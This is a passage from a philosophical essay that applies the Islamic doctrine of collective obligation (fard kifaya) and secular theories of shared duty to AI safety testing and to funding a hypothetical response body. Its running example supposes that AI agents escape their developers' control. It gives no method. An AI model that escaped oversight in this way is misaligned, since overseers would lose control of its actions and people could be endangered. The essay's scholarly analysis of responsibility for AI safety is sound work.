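One could argue that the duty also binds secular developers because people can discover it by reason, without scripture. This argument relies on natural law, the idea that some moral rules follow from the nature of people and the world. Historians disagree about whether Islamic law has a natural law tradition. *Natural Law and Natural Rights in Islamic Law* (2005) acknowledges that Patricia Crone and George Makdisi, two prominent scholars of Islam, flatly denied that it does.

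In *Islamic Natural Law Theories*, Emon (2010) argues that the duty can bind people outside the Muslim community. He starts with the old question of whether something is good because God does it, or God does it because it is good. If goodness depends wholly on God's will, people may be able to learn their duties only from revelation, but if God acts for the sake of the good, human reason has more room to work out what the good requires. The argument matters most in cases that scripture does not cover, such as AI. In *Where Revelation is Silent*, Emon (2010) describes these cases as the focus of his research.

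Emon divides the jurists into two camps, which he calls Hard and Soft Naturalists. The Hard Naturalists, including al-Jassas and the Mu'tazili theologian Abu al-Husayn al-Basri, held that good and bad are real, fixed and discoverable by reason. The Soft Naturalists, including al-Ghazali, al-Razi, al-Qarafi, al-Tufi and al-Shatibi, mostly belonged to the Ash'ari school of theology, which taught that God alone decides what is good. In Emon's account, they still allowed people to reason from human benefit (*maslaha*) to law, because they believed God had chosen out of grace to create the world for humanity's benefit.

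All seven of these jurists also helped develop the rules of collective obligation. If Emon is right about them, extending those rules by reason would be fairly natural. Anyone can see that people need to stay alive, that a dangerous model threatens their lives and that somebody has to test it. Al-Juwayni's story of the rich neighbours who let a man starve doesn't depend on scripture either, since a reader of any religion can see why all the neighbours are to blame.

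But Koujah (2015), in *A Critical Review Essay of Anver M. Emon's Islamic Natural Law Theories*, calls Emon's reading of the Soft Naturalists strained and checks it against the Arabic. One disagreement is over a pronoun in al-Ghazali's *Shifa al-Ghalil*, a book on legal analogy. Emon takes al-Ghazali to mean that reason can evaluate benefit with or without an express law to support it. According to Koujah, the pronoun refers to "the aim of the Lawgiver", which al-Ghazali has just illustrated with the preservation of life. On that reading, reason can recognise the preservation of life as one of God's aims, but the benefit al-Ghazali discusses lies in the law God made and not in nature generally.

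On both readings, people can recognise through reason that saving lives is important. The readings differ over whether recognising this creates a duty. Koujah explains that, for the Ash'aris, a person may judge something good because it serves their interests, but that judgment creates no duty. Koujah's reading seems stronger on this point, at least for al-Ghazali, who distinguished what people want from what God aims at and gave legal weight only to God's aims.

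Hard Naturalists hold that reason shows everyone the same duties, so their theory does bind unbelievers. Yet it also relies on a just God who made the world for human benefit. A Muslim can use the theory to understand why an atheist engineer has a duty, but the engineer has no more reason to accept this theology than to accept revelation.

### A proposal people can accept for their own reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to do better. An overlapping consensus is more stable because its members would still support the principles if they became more powerful.

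Fard kifaya could be offered to AI developers and governments without its theology. The proposal would keep both clauses of the jurists' rule: if enough people perform the duty, the rest are released from it, and if nobody does, everyone who could have performed it is at fault. A Muslim could accept the rule as God's command, while a secular engineer might accept it out of concern for the people at risk. They would not have to agree on whether someone who runs a safety test has performed an act of worship.

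Muslim participation needs an Islamic justification, and scholars have suggested several. Rawls discussed the work of Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese legal scholar who defends constitutional government and equal rights by giving the Quran's earlier, Meccan message priority over the later rules from Medina. Most classical jurists would have rejected this method because they held that later verses override earlier ones where they conflict. In *The True, the Good and the Reasonable* (2008), Mohammad Fadel instead looks for support in established Sunni theology and law.

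The political theorist Andrew March, who also works with the mainstream legal tradition, surveys four Islamic approaches to what Muslims owe non-Muslims in *Sources of moral obligation to non-muslims in the fiqh al-aqalliyyat*. One relies on commands in revelation, another on contracts and a third on consequences. The fourth, which March finds in recent writing for Muslim minorities, tries to justify a much richer relationship of obligation and solidarity.

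Some of these approaches would support a duty about AI better than others. Contracts can bind a Muslim engineer to her employer and her fellow citizens, but a model built in California can also harm people in Peru, with whom she has no agreement. An argument from consequences covers them only as long as protecting them brings the right benefits. Solidarity gives her a steadier reason to care about them.

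The proposal's weakness is that people can decline it. A duty imposed by God binds people whether or not they sign up to it, but if the duty rests only on agreement, the most reckless developer can stay out and then deny that it has broken any promise. Rawls also had in mind the citizens of a democracy, who share institutions and a political culture. Rival companies in the United States and China share much less, and they might keep the rules only while it suited them, which is the kind of truce Rawls thought unstable.

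Still, of the three arguments, this seems the best way to reach people outside Islam. Muslims may conclude from the other two that an atheist has a duty, but those arguments give the atheist no reason to perform it. A developer that refuses to sign may still be violating principles it already accepts if it endangers people.

### Without a judgment after death

Neglecting a collective obligation is a sin, but the jurists rarely prescribed a worldly penalty for it. This raises the question of what remains of the duty for people who do not expect God to judge them.

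On the definition that Miqdadi quotes, the duty may not bind people outside the Muslim community, because that definition makes punishment for omission part of what an obligation is. The Mu'tazila could reply that when rich neighbours let a man starve, God punishes them because what they did was wrong, and it would have been wrong even if nobody ever judged them. The jurists' account of collective obligations partly supports this reply. For Ibn Daqiq al-Id, the result is what matters, and a drowning man needs saving whatever his rescuers believe about the afterlife.

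Motivation is a separate problem. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, a shared penalty as large as the benefit roughly halves the chance that ten people will leave a task undone, and a penalty half that size cuts it by about a third. Belief in judgment can therefore make groups more likely to act in this model, though most act even without it. A believer may also expect a penalty far larger than these, from a judge who knows exactly what each person knew.

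Al-Ghazali considered a similar question in *al-Mustasfa*, his main work on legal theory. The Mu'tazila had argued that a powerful king who sees a weak man about to die will want to save him, even if the king has no religion and expects neither reward nor thanks. They took this as evidence that reason recognises the good without revelation. Al-Ghazali accepted that the king would want to help, but he argued that this is because the king imagines himself in the dying man's place or has come to associate rescue with praise.

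If al-Ghazali is right, people without religious belief will often perform a rescue, but their motives will be weaker when they cannot see the victim and nobody is watching. A developer's private tests largely fit this description, since the people a model might harm are strangers, most of whom will never know that anyone skipped a test. A secular version of the duty would therefore have to make the victims and the testing more visible. Developers could have their engineers meet people harmed by earlier failures, and they could publish which tests they ran and who ran them, so that careful work earns praise and omissions are hard to hide.

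## What does it add to secular accounts of shared duty?

People outside Islam have little reason to borrow fard kifaya if secular thinkers already have an equally good account of shared duty. Zulfiqar writes that it has no easy parallel in other legal traditions. That seems right about the category as a whole, but parts of it have close parallels. Under England's Statute of Winchester of 1285, the people of a district all had to compensate the victim of a robbery unless some of them caught the robber, in which case nobody had to pay. By 1998, according to *Collective Inaction and Epistemic Agency*, several European countries and ten American states also had laws requiring bystanders to help in an emergency, usually with minor penalties. But each of these laws deals with one kind of danger, whereas Muslim jurists put rescue, burial, medicine and the courts under a single rule.

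Philosophers have come closer than legislators to this kind of duty, and an invented case helps to compare their theories. Four AI laboratories and a regulator could fund an independent body that sends engineers to help whenever AI agents escape or somebody steals a model. The body would cost £20 million a year, and each of the five can spare £10 million, so any two could fund it together but none could alone. All five know that the body is needed, but none has offered money.

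### Can five separate organisations fail together?

Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, called collective responsibility a "barbarous notion". He was writing soon after the Second World War, when people were arguing over the guilt of ordinary Germans, and he also had in mind theologians such as Reinhold Niebuhr, who taught that everyone is involved in everyone else's sins. Lewis objected that if guilt is literally shared, one person's conduct is morally no different from another's. Another philosopher had argued that when a poor woman steals a loaf for her starving children, society is as responsible for the theft as she is. Lewis replied that "society" is an abstraction and cannot be guilty of anything. He thought her neighbours may be to blame for leaving her in need, though not for the theft, and each only in proportion to what they could have done to help.

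On the majority reading, the jurists' phrase "everyone sins" means that each person answers for their own omission. This is much the same as Lewis's view of the loaf, although the phrase sounds like the doctrine he was attacking. Lewis also denied that merit can be shared. The jurists' rule is compatible with that, because people who stay at home while others bury the dead no longer have the duty but do not earn the gravediggers' reward.

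Lewis and al-Ghazali disagree mainly about ignorance. Lewis held that people are guilty only of conduct they considered wrong, while al-Ghazali also blamed those who should have inquired. A laboratory director who never asked what would happen if the lab's agents escaped, without it ever occurring to her that she should, would be innocent on Lewis's view but not on al-Ghazali's. Al-Ghazali's rule is better suited to AI, where a director could otherwise avoid many duties by asking no questions.

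In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held describes strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another and do nothing. She argues that they could be responsible for failing to act as a group, even though they have no leader and no way of making decisions. This holds only if the right action is obvious to a reasonable person and clearly likely to turn out well. If people would first have to agree on what to do, they may instead be at fault for not organising themselves. That failure fits the five organisations better, since reasonable people could disagree about whether the response body should be a charity, a company or a public office.

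Held added that when such a group is responsible for a failure, every member is too, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects with a version of the subway case in which two passengers could stop the attacker but one could not. One passenger calls the police and asks the others who will help, but they avoid eye contact. The passengers have still failed to act together, but it seems wrong to blame the one who tried. Schmid concludes that people can fail as a group if they are jointly aware of the failure as theirs, and that the blame then falls on those who refused.

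One laboratory might write to the other four, offer its £10 million and hear nothing back. Under the jurists' rule, only those who could have done more are at fault, and this laboratory, like the sick man who shouts from his window, has done what it could. Schmid's theory also clears the laboratory, but the jurists' rule is simpler because it doesn't require an explanation of how a group of strangers can be aware of anything.

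In *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, Petersson (2007) considers somebody trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. If failing to prevent a death were enough for blame, every pair of people who did not lift the girder would be to blame, including pairs who had never heard of the accident. Five organisations would make ten such pairs. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö would hold groups responsible on this causal basis, by analogy with strict liability. Petersson answers that strict liability exists to compensate victims and prevent harm, and sets aside who deserves blame. He would blame only groups that could have helped and knowingly chose not to. The jurists similarly distinguished liability for damage from sin.

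### A duty before there is an organisation

If the five are to blame for not organising, somebody must have had a duty to organise them. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right and can therefore bear responsibility. Such a group can reach conclusions that none of its members accept.

Suppose a laboratory's three directors agree that it should help fund the response body if the danger is real, the body would be useful and the laboratory can afford it. Each director rejects a different one of these conditions, so none wants to pay. But if they vote on the conditions one at a time, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the laboratory is committed to paying. If it then doesn't pay, it goes back on its own decision, even though no director agreed with it.

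This fills a gap in the Islamic account, which can attribute sin only to the individual people behind a company, but it does not help with the five as a group. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) lists what a group needs to be an agent, including the ability to make and honour commitments. The laboratories and the regulator each have that ability, but the five together lack it until they set up some joint arrangement.

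In *Group duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins also holds that only a group with a decision-making procedure can have a duty. On her account, people who say that a crowd on a beach ought to rescue a swimmer are referring to duties of the individual bathers. If the bathers share a goal, each should do their part on the assumption that the others will do theirs. Otherwise, each should do the best they can given what they expect the others to do. In an earlier paper, *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*, Collins described a duty to take steps towards forming a group that is able to act. A laboratory could fulfil this duty by calling a meeting, or by responding when someone else calls one.

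Holly Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, agrees that it is a mistake to assign obligations to uncoordinated groups, and thinks it especially unhelpful to people trying to work out what they should do themselves. One of her alternatives is to "build better people", who will coordinate willingly and spontaneously. Al-Shatibi had a similar hope when he told communities to train children for the work that suits them.

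Bill Wringe, by contrast, argues that an unorganised group, even the whole of humanity, can have a duty without being an agent, because a statement of the duty can be addressed to its members. This resembles the view of those jurists who thought that God's command binds the community as a single body, but it also explains how a town's failure becomes each resident's fault, which their view did not. According to Schulz's *So What's My Part?* (2023), Wringe holds that each member has a duty to contribute because the group has a duty to get the thing done.

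Schulz shows why this order matters. One person's emissions make no noticeable difference to the climate, so a duty to cut them looks pointless for that person alone, but it makes more sense as a share of what everybody must do together. The same argument applies to a voter who writes to a politician about AI safety. One letter will almost certainly change nothing, but a great many might, and the jurists' rule gives little guidance on contributions that small.

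*Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2021) sets three conditions for a duty that several people hold jointly. There must be a morally important problem that they can solve only together. Enough of them must conclude, after conscientious thought, that a particular joint solution is the best one. They must also be able to find individual contributions that fit together. The response body meets the first condition because it needs two funders. The standard example of a collective obligation in Islamic law, a drowning man whom any swimmer could save, does not meet it and so falls outside the theory.

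### Members, neighbours and contributors

Zulfiqar draws on the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described communal obligations in *Law's Empire* (1986). These are duties people have as members of a family, a neighbourhood or a political community, often without having chosen to join. Dworkin thought these duties were genuine only if members regard them as special to the group and owed personally to each of the other members, and if the group's practices show equal concern for everyone in it. The jurists also thought people could have duties to a community without agreeing to them.

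Collective obligation has little else in common with Dworkin's communal obligations. It ends once somebody has done enough, whereas a woman who owes her sick mother a visit is not excused because her brother went yesterday. Dworkin's duties also depend on a relationship of equal concern. Four competing laboratories and the official who inspects them hardly have such a relationship, so under his theory they have no communal obligation to fund the response body. The need for that body could still give rise to a collective obligation.

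In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young based shared responsibility on people's part in causing a problem. In her main example, sweatshop clothing, shoppers, retailers and factory owners may all follow the accepted rules and still keep up a system that treats workers unjustly. Young held that everyone who contributes to such a system has a responsibility to join others in changing it. She did not want to treat contributors as guilty, but she thought others could criticise them for doing too little. Her model is about injustice rather than accidents, but it fits AI fairly well if laboratories earn money by exposing other people to danger.

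In *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, Elizabeth Kahn seeks a firmer basis for such responsibilities. Kahn proposes that people likely to contribute to structural injustice in future have a precautionary duty now to prevent that contribution, and links this to Collins's duty to form a group. On this view, a laboratory planning a more dangerous model would have to start organising before training it.

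The verdicts on the five organisations then differ as follows.

| Account | Who has failed | In what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis | Individual directors and officials | Whatever each could have done and knew they should do |
| Held | The five together, and each of them | Funding the body, or agreeing on a way to decide what to fund |
| List and Pettit | Each organisation, but not the five as a group | Acting on its own responsibilities |
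| Collins | Each organisation separately | Approaching the others and responding to them |
| Wringe | The five together, and each of them | The shared duty, and each one's contribution to it |
| Schwenkenbecher | The five jointly, if enough of them would judge this solution the best | Providing the body, and contributing to it |
| Young | Each organisation that adds to the danger | Joining with others to reduce it |
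| Most jurists | Everyone in the five who could have paid or pressed others to pay | Making sure that the body exists |

### Where the jurists have more detailed rules

The jurists' rule first assigns the duty to everyone who could help. Suppose a wealthy charitable foundation has no connection with AI but knows about the missing response body and could pay half its cost. Young's model gives the foundation no responsibility because it has not contributed to the danger, while the jurists' rule gives it the same duty as the laboratories. That is an advantage if the aim is to fund the body, though the foundation may think it harsh to share a duty with the companies that created the need.

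Honest disagreement also matters less under the jurists' rule. If the four laboratories and the regulator think carefully and reach five different conclusions about what kind of body would be best, Schwenkenbecher's second condition fails and they have no joint obligation to set one up. For the jurists, the need and the duty to meet it in some adequate way would remain. The closest secular equivalent is Held's duty to find a way of deciding.

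The rules for assigning the duty also add a good deal. If three of the laboratories went bankrupt, only the fourth and the regulator could pay, and each would have an individual obligation. A secular theorist could easily reach the same result, since Schulz notes that shares would be easy to work out if the work could be divided in only one way. But the jurists also held that if one of the remaining parties refuses, the duty spreads to whoever is next nearest, which here might be the foundation or a regulator in another country.

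The largest difference concerns when one party may rely on others to act. Suppose a laboratory hears a rumour that two of its rivals have agreed to pay. According to the description of Collins's book, people who share no goal should do their best given "whatever they happen to believe the others will do". Read literally, this lets the laboratory spend its money elsewhere if it believes the rumour. The jurists require a preponderant belief to be well founded, so the laboratory would need better evidence, such as a signed agreement. Collins could add a similar requirement without changing much else in the theory.

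In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, a reply to Collins, Schwenkenbecher comes somewhat closer to the jurists by making what people know the first consideration in deciding what they owe together. The article opens with two riders who stopped to help a friend after a bad fall. They could see everything they needed to know, but the jurists also dealt with the harder case of people who cannot see whether anyone has helped.

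### Who pays?

If two of the five organisations pay £10 million each, the body exists and the other three have done nothing wrong under the jurists' rule. An equal division would have cost each of the five £4 million. The two that paid have each given £6 million more than that, and the other three have each saved £4 million and received the same protection. When the body needs another £20 million the following year, the rule gives the three that did not pay no greater duty to contribute than the two that did.

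This is unfair, and it also makes the body less likely to exist. A laboratory that expects to be left with half the bill every year has a reason to wait for someone else to offer first. The jurists promised that God would reward those who act, which would make paying more attractive to a believer, but a company is unlikely to consider that reward when deciding whether to pay.

Secular theories do only a little better. Schulz compares a group's duty to ten party guests' shared claim to a cake. Even if the guests know that the cake belongs to all of them, none can know how much to take without a principle such as equal division. Schulz calls such a principle a "distributive scheme" and argues that most theorists of group duty have paid little attention to which scheme is right. Applied to laboratories, Collins's advice to respond to the others and Schwenkenbecher's advice to think in terms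 of "we" both amount to telling the laboratories to work out their shares.

Young offered more guidance than most, suggesting that we consider how much power each party has over the problem, how much it benefits from the present arrangement, how strong its interest in change is, and whether it belongs to a group that can already act together. A laboratory that earned half the industry's profits would then have reason to pay more than £4 million. The jurists had some similar ideas. Al-Jassas divided the burden of war between those with money and those with health, and al-Juwayni let equally learned scholars draw lots. But they were answering particular problems and did not turn these ideas into a general rule about fair shares.

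Explaining what free riders do wrong requires a further principle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people accept restrictions in a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. On that principle, the two laboratories that paid could demand a contribution from the other three, whereas the jurists' rule gives them no right to demand one. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that nobody can create a debt by giving people benefits they did not ask for. A laboratory that never wanted the response body could raise the same objection. The objection would be weak if the laboratory's own agents might cause the next emergency, because the body would then also protect other people from the laboratory.

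The regulator could solve this problem by charging each of the four laboratories £5 million. Collins and Lawford-Smith's *The Transfer of Duties* describes how individuals can pass duties to a state and receive different ones in return. Similarly, the laboratories would hand over their duty to organise a response body and take on a duty to pay the charge. None of them could then save money by waiting for the others.
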